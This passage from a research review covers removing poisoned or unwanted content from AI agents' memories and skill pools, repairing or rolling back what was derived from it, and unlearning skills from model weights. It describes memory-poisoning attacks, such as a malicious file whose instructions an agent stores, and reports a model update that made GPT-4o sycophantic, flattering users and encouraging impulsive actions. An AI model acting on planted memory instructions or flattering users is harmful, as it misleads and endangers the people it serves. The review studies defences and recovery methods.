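Most systems don't keep the records that selective removal needs. The survey by Wang and colleagues covers seven memory systems, including MemGPT, Mem0 and A-MEM. All seven at least partly support writing and retrieving memories, but none has a full mechanism for spotting outdated memories, resolving conflicts or checking a memory against its evidence.

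*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, 66 with forgetting it, and only 27 offer any way to roll back its effects. None reports how often recovery from corrupted information succeeds or what resources it requires. The survey isn't exhaustive, but most of its searches targeted topics such as deletion and rollback, so the low counts are unlikely to result from a failure to look for them. The 27 works cover several kinds of rollback, from reverting a stored fact to reversing a payment, and the first kind would be enough for a skill pool.

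Ordinary deletion can leave copies in a system's own files. After Ameur and colleagues used Mem0 to delete all memories about three secrets, no live memory mentioned them, but all three were still in its database files, partly because Mem0 logs the text of deleted memories. This is a serious privacy problem, but it matters less for performance if the agent never reads those files.

Commercial chatbots have a related problem, where a fact can come back after a user tries to remove it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives examples from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. In the Copilot example, the user deleted the fact from the saved memories, but it was still in the chat history. The examples are single conversations, so they don't show how often this happens.

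Ohrimenko's own system, DeLLM, records everything the LLM is shown for each reply, and shows it at most five earlier messages, chosen by similarity to the new one. When the user deletes a message, DeLLM also deletes every reply for which the LLM was shown that message, either directly or through other replies. In a test with 100 invented people, the LLM's accuracy on deleted facts fell from 100% to 2.5%, close to the 1% to 1.7% of an LLM that had never seen them. When the user asked an ordinary chatbot with memory to forget a fact, it still answered 96% to 98.5% of the questions about it.

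DeLLM kept its accuracy on the other facts at 100%, but lineage deletion couldn't have removed those facts. They were in user messages, which DeLLM never treats as descendants. The result is therefore not evidence that lineage deletion avoids over-deletion. In a skill pool, the agent writes every entry, so no entry would have this protection.

A comparison with similarity search gives better evidence that the links are useful. Ohrimenko also tried deleting every message that resembled an unwanted fact. For this method to remove unwanted facts as thoroughly as DeLLM did, it had to delete so much that accuracy on the remaining facts fell to 25.8%.

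Even a perfect lineage record misses information that survives outside the lineage, like the deleted facts in *MemCut*. That experiment also tested whether further deletions would help. It used 456 invented secrets, each with about eight pieces of indirect evidence spread over weeks of messages. After the original disclosure was removed, an LLM could delete ten more messages from the twenty that best matched the request. The secrets were still recoverable in 39% to 76% of cases, depending on the memory system and the model.

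Ten deletions should have been enough, since the average secret could be removed with three well-chosen ones, but the right three were hard to find. In one example, the user wanted the agent to forget that the company had hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife. The evidence formed a chain of four links, from the contract to the firm's owner to her husband to his job, with two messages supporting each link. Deleting both messages for any one link would have broken the chain. The LLM deleted two messages from different links, so every link still had at least one message supporting it. The other six messages weren't on its list because they shared names with the request but little of its wording.

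A conclusion with redundant evidence can survive the loss of one source. This is useful when a source turns out to be wrong but the conclusion is sound, but it also makes an unwanted conclusion harder to delete. In *MemCut*, about 16 separate combinations of messages each revealed the average secret, and a successful deletion had to break all of them.

Asking the agent questions afterwards is a poor way to check whether the secrets are gone. In the simplest memory system, which stores every message word for word, the agent answered only 8% to 11% of the questions about the secrets after the extra deletions. When the researchers gave the same model the surviving evidence directly, it answered 41% to 46%. The memory still held evidence that the agent had not retrieved, and a differently worded question might bring it up.

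## Can descendants be repaired, or an earlier version restored, instead of deleting them?

Repairing descendants can recover more performance than deleting them, and restoring an earlier version can completely undo the damage to a skill pool. Both depend on records that must be started before the damage occurs. In the ten-task example, the office agent solves eight tasks if we delete only skill A and seven if we also delete B and C. If we instead rebuild the date steps in B and C, it solves all ten. Restoring the pool from before A was added gives seven, because that pool was empty.

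Real descendants are harder to rebuild. In the most detailed experiment on repair, more than half of the descendants that seemed repairable stayed out of use, even when the system tried to rebuild as many as it could.

### Deleting and re-deriving

The idea of rebuilding conclusions after a premise fails is much older than LLMs. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, which stored each of a reasoning program's beliefs with its justifications. Each justification was a set of other beliefs that together were enough to support that belief. When the program retracted a belief, the system suspended the beliefs that depended on it, then reinstated those that still had a justification.

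Databases have a similar problem with materialized views, which are stored results of queries. When a row is deleted from a table, the database has to correct every stored result that used it, preferably without recomputing them all. Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian (1993), in *Maintaining Views Incrementally*, proposed two methods. Counting tracks the number of ways to derive each row of the result. As PostgreSQL Wiki's *Incremental View Maintenance* explains, the database should delete the row only when this number reaches zero. Delete-and-rederive deletes every row that may no longer be derivable, then puts back those it can still derive.

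Counting supports can fail when items support each other. Suppose the office agent concludes from an email that a supplier is American, and from this that its invoices put the month first. Later the agent treats the date format as further evidence that the supplier is American. If the email turns out to be about another company, the two conclusions still support each other, so neither count reaches zero. Delete-and-rederive removes both and restores neither, because neither can be derived from what remains.

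*Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SBU, a system that deletes private information from an agent's memory. SBU first blocks the agent from retrieving the unwanted memory. It then follows the links to summaries and other entries derived from that memory, lowers the support count of each shared entry, and deletes those that reach zero. Entries with other support stay, according to the paper's text, but its formula deletes every descendant, including these shared entries.

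Counting works only if each remaining support is enough by itself. A database counts complete derivations, so a row with one derivation left is still correct. An agent that counts parents instead can keep a flawed skill. After A is deleted, skill C still has one parent, the skill about polite emails, so C stays in the pool and still reads dates month-first. The email skill may explain why C's reminders are polite, but it doesn't support their dates. Certificates avoid this problem for yes-or-no conclusions because each one is enough to establish the whole answer, but a skill that mixes sound and flawed parts has to be rewritten.

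### How MemoRepair rebuilds a lineage

When someone deletes or corrects a source, the system in *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) combines delete-and-rederive with a choice of which descendants are worth rebuilding.

1. It withdraws the source and all recorded descendants, so the agent can't use any of them during the repair.
2. It decides how to rebuild each descendant. It can repeat a stored calculation, have a model rewrite a summary or skill from sound material, or retrain a skill in a model's weights. If none of these is possible, the descendant stays out.
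3. It chooses which descendants to rebuild. If one needs another, it must choose both.
4. It rebuilds them in order, starting with those that others need, and tests each replacement.
5. It returns the replacements that pass to service. A replacement that fails stays out, along with everything that needs it.

Sound material means everything outside the lineage, plus the corrected source if there is one. If someone corrects skill A to say that London files put the day first, the agent can rebuild B and C from the new rule, but if someone only deletes A, the agent has to find the right rule elsewhere.

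Agents can still act on an item after it has been marked invalid. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave memory systems an outdated policy and its replacement, then had agents make decisions using what the systems returned. Two systems, Graphiti and a version of Mem0 with its protective default switched off, ranked the outdated policy above the new one every time. Agents using them chose an unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling the agents to ignore outdated facts only reduced this to 37.2%, because nothing in the returned text showed which policy was outdated. Filtering out the marked records before the agents saw them reduced the rate to zero.

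### Choosing what to rebuild

Some descendants cost more to rebuild than they are worth. Let $w_i$ be the value of rebuilding item $i$, $c_i$ the cost, and $\lambda$ the weight given to cost. With $x_i = 1$ if the system rebuilds the item and $x_i = 0$ if it doesn't, MemoRepair solves

$$\max_x \sum_i (w_i - \lambda c_i)\,x_i \quad \text{with } x_i \le x_j \text{ whenever } i \text{ needs } j$$

It also excludes items it cannot rebuild. Suppose skill A has four descendants in a larger version of the office agent's pool, and $\lambda = 0.5$.

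| Skill | Needs | Value | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: checklist for cleaning date columns | – | 1 | 8 | −3 |
| B: monthly sales reports | D | 4 | 4 | +2 |
| C: payment reminders | D | 5 | 6 | +2 |
| E: yearly summary | B | 1 | 6 | −2 |

There are 16 ways to choose from four skills, but only seven of them include everything the chosen skills need.

| Skills rebuilt | Total net value |
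|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| D | −3 |
| B and D | −1 |
| C and D | −1 |
| B, C and D | +1 |
| B, D and E | −3 |
| All four | −1 |

The best choice is to rebuild B, C and D. If we considered B and C separately, we would rebuild neither, because neither alone is valuable enough to justify rebuilding D.

With 40 descendants there are about a trillion combinations, so trying them all is impractical. MemoRepair turns the choice into a minimum-cut problem, which computers can solve quickly. The problem is like a network of pipes between a tap and a drain. A pipe runs from the tap to each skill with a positive net value, and from each skill with a negative net value to the drain. Each of these pipes has a capacity equal to the size of that value. Pipes of unlimited capacity run from each skill to the skills it needs.

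A cut blocks enough pipes to stop all water from reaching the drain, and the minimum cut does so with the least total capacity. The skills still connected to the tap are the ones to rebuild. The unlimited pipes are too expensive to block, so anything a chosen skill needs stays connected too. Writing $p_i$ for the net value of skill $i$, the capacity of a cut is

$$\sum_{p_i > 0} p_i \; - \sum_{i \text{ chosen}} p_i$$

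The left sum doesn't depend on the choice of what to rebuild, so the smallest cut gives the highest total net value. In the example, rebuilding nothing corresponds to blocking the pipes from the tap to B and C, which have a combined capacity of 4. Rebuilding B, C and D corresponds to blocking only the pipe from D to the drain, which has a capacity of 3. The total net value of rebuilding all three is therefore $4 - 3 = 1$, as in the table.

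MemoRepair weighs cost against value because its method doesn't work with a strict limit on total cost. Such a limit would turn the choice into a form of the knapsack problem, for which no known fast method always finds the best answer.

### What MemoRepair recovered

Zhao and colleagues tested MemoRepair on records from ToolBench, where agents call outside software, and MemoryArena, where tasks span several sessions. They simulated deleted sources, corrected sources, and changes to the software the agents used. The table shows the results for deletions on ToolBench. A score of zero would mean no loss, so we can use the scores to calculate the recovered share.

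| Remedy | Score | Recovered share | Relative repair cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | −2.78 | 0% | – |
| Lineage removal | −1.96 | 29% | 0 |
| Selective repair (MemoRepair) | −1.60 | 42% | 0.61 |
| Full repair | −1.54 | 45% | 1.00 |

Selective repair had a bigger advantage over lineage removal when the source was corrected instead of deleted. After corrections on ToolBench, selective repair recovered 60% and lineage removal recovered 29%. After deletions on MemoryArena, they recovered 15% and 10%, respectively.

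These figures don't measure how well an agent performed, because the score comes from the state of the stored items and not from tasks that an agent carried out. If a task uses $A$ affected items, of which $U$ have no tested replacement and $L$ are still available in their outdated form, its score is

$$s = 1 - \frac{U + \tfrac{1}{2}L}{A}$$

The reported score is the average of $s - 1$ over all tasks, in percentage points. An outdated item left in use counts against both $U$ and $L$, for a penalty of 1.5, while a missing item has a penalty of 1 and a repaired one has none. The formula therefore guarantees that lineage removal scores higher than no action and that every successful repair scores higher than removal. But the office agent solved fewer tasks after lineage removal than before it, and that removal would still count as an improvement under this score.

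The reported scores also don't fit the formula. If the penalty is 1 for a missing item and 1.5 for an outdated one, lineage removal should always recover exactly a third of the loss, but the scores imply 20% to 29% on ToolBench and 7% to 10% on MemoryArena. The researchers must have calculated the scores differently than they describe, so the recovered shares are only a rough guide.

Full repair succeeded more often after a source was corrected than after it was deleted. On ToolBench, it produced working replacements for 24.6% of the descendants eligible for rebuilding after deletions and 48.8% after corrections. On MemoryArena, the rates were 5.5% and 35.6%. The rate after deletions was low there because many descendants needed the deleted source as an input. Selective repair produced 91% to 94% as many replacements as full repair for 57% to 76% of the cost, so most of its failures were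 not due to its choice of what to rebuild.

Repair also depends on good tests and complete records. Checking only the format of replacements let through 88.6% of the bad ones, and checking only their performance on test tasks let through 29.8%. Using both checks let through none, but a replacement that passes both can still fail in situations the tests don't cover.

When researchers removed 1% of the links from the provenance record, MemoRepair left 17.7% of the affected items in use. When they removed 5%, it left 61.8%. These rates are close to what we would expect if MemoRepair could reach each item only through a chain of 19 links, since $1 - 0.99^{19} \approx 17\%$ and $1 - 0.95^{19} \approx 62\%$. Some of the missed items may have been sound, because MemoRepair treats every descendant as affected.

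Some lineages include trained weights as well as text. In a separate test where a skill was stored in a small trained add-on to a model, repairing the stored items recovered 30% of the calculated loss. Unlearning, which changes the weights to remove a skill, recovered 60%, and doing both recovered 75%.

Rewriting a skill doesn't help if the problem lies outside the skill. In *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (Hu, Liang and Zhu, 2026), an agent revised its skills for desktop software after every round. It repeatedly rewrote a skill for making an image's background transparent but succeeded at that task in only 2 of 35 rounds. The agent may have been clicking in the wrong place, which rewriting the skill might not fix.

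### When sound and harmful content are mixed

Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, compared seven recovery procedures on a memory store containing 30 harmful entries. The comparison uses a score called Recovery-Completeness:

$$\text{RC} = \frac{2EU}{E + U} \times R$$

$E$ is the share of harmful content removed, $U$ is the share of useful content kept, and $R$ measures how well the store prevents harmful content from returning. The fraction is the harmonic mean of $E$ and $U$, which is low if either is low. Doing nothing and emptying the store both score zero, because $E = 0$ in the first case and $U = 0$ in the second. A procedure that removed all of the harmful content and half of the useful content, with nothing harmful returning, would score 0.67.

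The best procedure, which deleted every entry whose recorded source was untrusted, scored 0.64 and eliminated four of the five kinds of harmful content. A detector that looked for suspicious wording scored only 0.036, because the harmful entries read like ordinary facts. Munirathinam created both the benchmark and the winning tool, so the result needs independent confirmation.

The fifth kind was a harmful instruction inside an otherwise sound entry from a trusted source. No automatic procedure except destructive methods removed any of these instructions, because deleting the entry would also delete the sound part. Munirathinam's tool sets such entries aside for a person to review. Skill C poses the same problem.

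*MemSecBench* (2026) tested 24 combinations of memory system, agent software and model against 310 attacks, and found that preserving harmless memories was the main obstacle to selective repair. Some repairs removed the threat but left the memory in a worse state.

### Restoring an earlier version

Restoring an earlier version brings back everything as it was, so there is no need to separate sound content from harmful content. If an agent only adds skills, deleting the newer ones recreates an old pool, as with the Terminal-Bench agent. If the agent also edits or deletes skills, restoring the pool requires a saved copy of the old text.

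Hu and colleagues' system keeps this kind of history. Their agent works from a frozen copy of the pool in each round, and the system saves every later change to a skill as a separate version in git and records which task prompted it. Somebody could use this history to restore the whole pool or a single skill, though the system doesn't do so automatically. Restoring only one skill has the same weakness as source-only removal.

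Repeating the later work without the harmful material can recover some of the sound learning lost by restoring an earlier version. In *Selective Revocation and Replay*, Uyar compared this with a more selective method on eight simulated series of tasks. In each, the agent read a malicious file, stored instructions from it, and then learned some useful facts. The table shows the results for an agent that stores memories as separate entries.

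| Remedy | Attack still works? | Accuracy on later questions about useful facts | Model calls after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | Yes | 0% | 8 |
| Deleting the source, the lineage or everything | No | 0% | 8 |
| Restoring an earlier version and repeating all later work | No | 75% | 17 |
| Deleting the lineage and repeating only the affected memory updates | No | 75% | 9 |

Restoring an earlier version and repeating everything preserved as much useful knowledge as repeating only the affected updates. The agent made eight calls with no remedy, and the full method added nine more while the selective method added one. The selective method no longer needed fewer calls when the agent kept its memory as a single summary that it continually rewrote, because repeating only the affected updates was then unsafe and the system had to restore an earlier version every time. A skill pool could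 have the same problem if the agent reads everything in it before writing anything new.

These small tests used simple rules in place of an LLM. Uyar also tried the selective method with a real LLM, Qwen2.5 14B, on two of the eight series. In all six runs, the attack stopped and the agent remembered the useful facts. But Uyar chose the two series for their clear results and told the system which file was malicious, so we don't know how well the method would work in ordinary use.

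### What restoring cannot undo

Restoring a skill pool doesn't reverse what the agent has already done elsewhere. If the office agent has sent reminders to customers who owe nothing, going back to an earlier pool won't unsend them.

Restoring an earlier version of an agent can make it repeat actions it has already taken. In their survey of always-on agents, Ding and colleagues describe how an agent that resumes from a saved state may word its requests slightly differently the second time. Outside software can mistake these for new requests and, for example, make the same payment twice. To prevent this, the system has to record actions it can't reverse and reuse their results when it repeats the work. Designers can also prepare a step that makes up for a mistake, such as a refund, but only for some actions.

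Developers can also restore an earlier version of a whole model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and returned users to an earlier version.

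OpenAI could restore the earlier version without first working out which part of the update had caused the problem, but doing so also gave up whatever the update had improved. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company had wanted to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective, and that it was testing new fixes after withdrawing the update. Restoring the earlier version changed how ChatGPT answered from then on, but users had already received advice from the withdrawn one.

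## How is a skill removed from a model's weights, and does it stay removed?

Researchers can suppress a skill in a model's weights while leaving most other abilities intact, but the skill usually returns after a little more training. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, found that chess models that had never learned a skill needed 5 to 20 times as much training data to acquire it as models that had learned and lost it. Training a fresh model on the treated model's outputs gives a more lasting result. Training a partly scrambled copy of the treated model instead of a fresh one takes less compute. At its strongest setting, this version takes 60–80% of the compute of retraining from scratch.

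### Why weights have no entry to delete

Removing one skill from a model's weights can damage others because the same weights contribute to many skills, whereas deleting an entry from a skill pool leaves the text of the other entries unchanged. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) recorded the activity of individual neurons, the small computing units inside a model, while the model solved school maths problems and wrote Python code. Two of the neurons they show responded strongly to both programming keywords and numbers, so switching these neurons off to remove coding could also damage arithmetic.

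Unlearning has to work from examples instead. A *forget set* contains examples of the skill to remove, and a *retain set* contains examples of what the model should still be able to do. The methods below are meant to make the model worse on the forget set without changing it much on the retain set.

A model can fail on the forget set and still have the skill. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a model that learned mathematical reasoning from data its developer had no right to use. If the developer trains it to fail the questions in that data, it may still solve many other hard problems. They call this wider ability a derived capability. Blocking only the original questions resembles source-only removal. Yoon and colleagues would reserve "unlearning" for methods that try to match a model retrained without the data. Most of the methods below aim only to stop the skill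 from appearing in the model's output.

### Gradient ascent and NPO

Training normally lowers a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. Gradient ascent does the opposite on the forget set. Researchers usually combine it with normal training on the retain set, so that the total to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = -L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}}$$

$L_{\text{forget}}$ has no upper limit. Reducing an answer's probability from one in a million to one in a billion still counts as progress, so training keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving that answer. This can ruin other abilities. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, had a model forget a tenth of the invented authors in TOFU. With the combined loss, the model's utility score, which covers the other authors and general facts,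 was 0.07, compared with 0.61 for a model retrained without the forgotten authors.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced NPO as a simple replacement for gradient ascent. Let $r$ be the probability that the model now gives to an unwanted answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss, as written in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), is the average over the forget set of

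$$\frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

This can't fall below zero, so there is a limit to what training can gain by making the answer even less likely. Differentiating the loss shows how strongly NPO pushes an answer down, compared with gradient ascent:

$$\frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}$$

At the start, $r = 1$ and NPO pushes as hard as gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, NPO's push falls to 18% of its initial strength once the answer is ten times less likely, and to 2% once it is a hundred times less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the push is still at 77% when the answer is a hundred times less likely. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

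A simplified version, SimNPO, had a utility score of 0.52 in the same TOFU test, far better than 0.07 but still below the retrained model. Unlearning can also have side effects that a test of separate facts would miss. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), models still identified two statements as true after unlearning, but answered incorrectly that one did not explain the other.

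### Misdirecting internal representations

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, changes what happens inside the model instead of training directly on its answers. As text passes through a model, each layer turns it into a list of numbers called activations, which the next layer uses. RMU picks one layer and minimises a loss with two parts, which *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) writes as

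$$\left\| M_\theta(x_F) - c\,\mathbf{u} \right\|^2 + \beta \left\| M_\theta(x_R) - M_{\theta_0}(x_R) \right\|^2$$

$M_\theta(x)$ is the layer's activations on text $x$, and $\theta_0$ is the original weights. The left term pushes the activations on forget examples $x_F$ towards a vector of length $c$ in a random direction $\mathbf{u}$, so the later layers receive little useful information. The right term keeps the activations on retain examples $x_R$ close to the original ones.

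RMU needs careful tuning. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) found that most settings either had no effect or significantly harmed the model's general abilities. Even well-tuned versions have side effects that barely change scores on MMLU, the usual test of general knowledge. McKinney and colleagues compared RMU with two other methods for removing knowledge of a restricted scientific topic from a seven-billion-parameter model: ELM, which trains the model to give fluent but uninformative answers, and their own method, K-FADE.

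| Model | Accuracy on the topic | General knowledge (MMLU) | Fluency, out of 10 | Change in answers to general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 58.4% | 7.2 | 0 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 57.5% | 6.71 | 0.053 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 56.7% | 6.86 | 0.067 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 57.2% | 6.91 | 0.029 |

The last column is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the model's word probabilities moved from the original. All three methods reduced accuracy on the topic by about the same amount and lowered MMLU by less than two points. But an average over many questions can easily hide failures on particular requests. The model treated with RMU produced gibberish when asked to summarise a harmless passage about the history of a disease, and the one treated with ELM could no longer describe a simple computer program.

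### Adjusting neurons or blocking the answer

Li and colleagues tried to remove skills without any training. Their first method, Neuron Adjust, changes neuron values while the model is running. It first measures each neuron's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on forget examples and on retain examples. When a neuron later takes a value $v$ that fits the forget examples better, the method usually replaces it with

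$$\mu_{\text{retain}} - \sigma_{\text{retain}} \cdot \frac{v - \mu_{\text{forget}}}{\sigma_{\text{forget}}}$$

Suppose a neuron's activation averages 4 on coding (standard deviation 1) and 1 on maths (standard deviation 0.5). An activation of 5 is one standard deviation above the coding average, so the method replaces it with 0.5, one standard deviation below the maths average. The neuron can still be used for maths but no longer carries the coding signal.

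An older method, Selective Pruning, switches neurons off completely. It could remove maths and keep coding, but using it to remove coding and keep maths made the models produce nonsense, even with 0.01% of neurons removed. Neuron Adjust was gentler but still affected skills that share neurons with the one being removed. Removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic from a model also caused large losses in one or more other languages.

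The second method, Key Space Detection, records the typical range of every neuron in a layer on forget examples. Together, these ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron. If a new question falls inside the box, the system stops and returns the message "Your query is not valid." In one model's last layer, a box extending 15 standard deviations on either side of the average contained nearly all maths questions, and coding questions began to fall inside only when it extended beyond 20.

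With this method, Llama-3-70B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 83%, from 47.5% to 8.1%. Its score on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, fell by 99%, from 61.1% to 0.5%. Its MMLU score barely changed, going from 64.9% to 64.8%. Li and colleagues report the best of three runs per experiment, so typical results may be a little worse.

Key Space Detection gets these excellent-looking numbers without changing the weights. It recognises questions that need the skill and refuses to answer them, which is closer to hiding an entry in a skill pool than to deleting it. Anyone who can run the model without the filter can use the whole skill. The tests used questions from the same two collections as the forget examples, so we don't know how many differently worded maths problems would get past the filter.

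### Subtracting a task vector

A *task vector* is a model's weights after training on something minus its weights before. If a weight was 2.0 before training and 2.7 afterwards, its entry in the task vector is +0.7. To remove a skill, one can fine-tune a copy of the model on the forget set, calculate the task vector, and subtract it from the original model's weights.

In *UNMERGE*, Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026) start from the task vector of the whole fine-tuned model, without using the copy, and look for the part of that vector that belongs to the forget set. For each layer, they find the main directions of the activations on forget examples and on retain examples. They then choose a small correction that covers the forget directions and avoids the retain directions.

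The simplest case, with one direction of each kind, shows the compromise. Let $c$ be the overlap between the two directions, from 0 if they are perpendicular to 1 if they are identical. Their exact solution then subtracts this fraction of the task vector along the forget direction:

$$\frac{1}{1 + \gamma + \lambda c^2}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight on protecting the retain direction and $\gamma$ the weight on keeping the correction small. With $\gamma = 0$ and $\lambda = 3$, the method subtracts all of the unwanted skill if it has no overlap with wanted ones, and only a quarter of it if the overlap is complete. Greater overlap therefore leaves more of the unwanted skill in the model.

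On image classifiers, UNMERGE improved a combined score for forgetting and retention by up to about 24% over a method that takes similar time. For language models, the only evidence is a preliminary test on a three-billion-parameter model. UNMERGE can't remove a random selection of individual examples, because these have no directions of their own, but it can detect such cases before changing any weights.

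### Is the skill gone?

One way to test whether a skill stays removed is to train the treated model further and see how quickly the skill returns. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models treated with gradient ascent or NPO quickly regained the removed knowledge when trained again on the data they were meant to forget. Models treated with the paper's own method, DareU, resisted relearning better, but not as well as models retrained without that data.

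A skill can also return without training on examples of it. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes models that seemed to have lost their mathematical ability after further training. The ability returned when the researchers trained the models only on the format of answers.

A capable model may learn any related skill quickly, so fast relearning doesn't by itself prove that unlearning left something behind. Marosi and Antal's experiment adds the right comparison, a similar model that never had the skill. They trained small models to predict chess moves. The skill was responding to check, when a player has to get the king out of danger. Some models learned it normally, while others were given the same games but no training signal for the replies to check.

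Marosi and Antal then removed the skill from models that had it, using four methods. These were gradient ascent, a form of RMU, and a shorter and a longer period of continued training without the signal for replies to check. They then restored the signal and measured how much training each model needed to give legal replies a combined probability of 60%. To make the comparison fair, they started counting for the never-trained model only once it gave legal replies the same probability as the treated model did when its retraining began.

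Even from the same starting score, never-trained models needed 5 to 20 times as much data as treated models, depending on the method of removal. The score can't explain the difference, so the treated models' weights must have retained something useful that their moves didn't show. When Marosi and Antal restored the training signal for only a tenth of the moves that answer a check, 51 of 52 treated models reached the target, compared with 5 of 13 never-trained ones. Half of the 52 had already reached it by the end of a short warm-up, before the signal was restored.

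The gradient-ascent models showed the clearest sign of a trace during that warm-up. Within 12 training steps, and without any training signal for replies to check, the share of probability they gave to legal replies, as opposed to replies that left the king in danger, rose to between 0.81 and 0.91. In never-trained models, that share moved by less than 0.03. Gradient ascent seems to have disrupted the use of the skill without erasing much of it, and ordinary chess training repaired the disruption.

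The gap was smaller for other skills. Among models that write molecules as strings of text, never-trained models needed 4 to 11 times as much data to learn to close a ring. For matching English verbs to their subjects, never-trained models needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as much, so having had the skill before sometimes gave no advantage. Neither gradient ascent nor withdrawing the training signal had fully removed that skill. The models in these comparisons had at most 300 million parameters, so the factor of 5 to 20 shouldn't be applied directly to today's largest models.

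### Withheld skills get cheaper to acquire

Even a model with no trace of a skill may be easy to teach. The chess models that were never trained on the skill had learned much of what they needed from the rest of the game. Marosi and Antal also trained models only on games without checks. At the first check in a new game, these models ranked the move actually played as the best legal reply in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for normally trained models. The main thing they hadn't learned was that check makes other moves illegal.

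The best never-trained chess models therefore needed less than 1% as much data as a model starting from random weights, or 3.1–7.5% counting the warm-up. To check that these models weren't just faster learners in general, Marosi and Antal also taught them an artificial rule, made by scrambling the labels of the correct moves. A model starting from random weights learned this rule as easily as the real one, but the same trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn it as to learn the real one.

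Teaching the missing skill also took less data as the models improved at everything else. Marosi and Antal measured this improvement by the log odds that a normally trained model with the same general performance would reach on the skill. Each additional unit of log odds reduced the data needed about tenfold in chess and web text, and about fourfold for molecules. In chess, the target was a probability of 60%, and one unit above that is 80%. A model whose general performance matches that of a normally trained model at 80% therefore needs about a tenth as much data to learn the skill as one that matches a normally trained model at 60%.

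They found the same trend in a seven-billion-parameter model that had never been trained to name the capitals of countries. In the first of two runs, teaching it the capitals from three successive points in its training took 15%, 11% and 1.8% of the data needed when starting from random weights. In the second run, it took 22%, 12% and 1.1%. Neither run reached the target when the teaching started from earlier points.

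Even a perfect removal method would only make a skill as hard to relearn as it is for a model that never had it to learn, and that difficulty shrinks as models get better.

### Distilling the treated model into a fresh one

If the traces are in the weights, one solution is to copy the model's behaviour into a new model and discard the old weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first showed why changing the behaviour isn't enough. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another only on English. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English one until their outputs were practically the same, which is the ideal result for most unlearning methods. But when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only one.

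A student that started from random weights and was trained on the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English model, so the outputs apparently passed on little or no Korean. In other cases, students have picked up a teacher's hidden traits, most consistently when the two started from the same weights.

In practice there is no perfect English-only model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues first used ordinary unlearning and then distilled the result into a fresh model. They tried three unlearning methods: the combined loss from gradient ascent, RMU, and MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next words. Distillation slowed relearning after all three, in some cases almost to the rate of a model that had never seen the unwanted data. It worked less well when the unlearning had gone badly. In a test of removing multiplication and division,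 RMU left only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for MaxEnt, and the student distilled from the RMU model was less resistant to relearning.

Training a completely fresh model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version, UNDO, which only partly destroys the old weights before distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{treated}} + \alpha\beta N$$

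$N$ is random noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the student starts with 40% of each old weight plus 6% of the noise. It is then trained to imitate the treated model, and this training restores the wanted abilities but not the removed one. A higher $\alpha$ makes the removed skill harder to relearn, but the repair takes longer. For Korean, $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably, but the arithmetic skills needed at least 0.55.

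At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the compute that retraining takes. It reduced labelling even more, needing labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires somebody to check all of it.

The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with two billion parameters. UNDO still slowed relearning, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the model's original training. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown the full benefit on a model of practical size.

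Distilling back into the old weights takes much less compute but probably loses this benefit. In *Divergence Decoding* (2026), Merchant and Levy train two small helper models, one with the unwanted data and one without it. They use the difference between the helpers to adjust the large model's word probabilities, then train the large model to produce the adjusted probabilities without the helpers. On TOFU, the resulting model leaked no more than a retrained model when asked the same questions repeatedly. But this test doesn't measure how fast the model relearns, and the experiment with English and Korean suggests that a model can pass such a test and still relearn quickly.

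*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) cites a comparison of other methods in which those most resistant to relearning also had the lowest accuracy. It also cites a proof that someone who knows how a method slows relearning can design further training that lets the model relearn at the original speed.

### Treating models already fine-tuned from the original

By the time somebody finds a harmful skill, other people may have fine-tuned the model for their own purposes. These models are its descendants, and running a full unlearning procedure on each would be expensive. McKinney and colleagues propose calculating the change once and adding it to every descendant:

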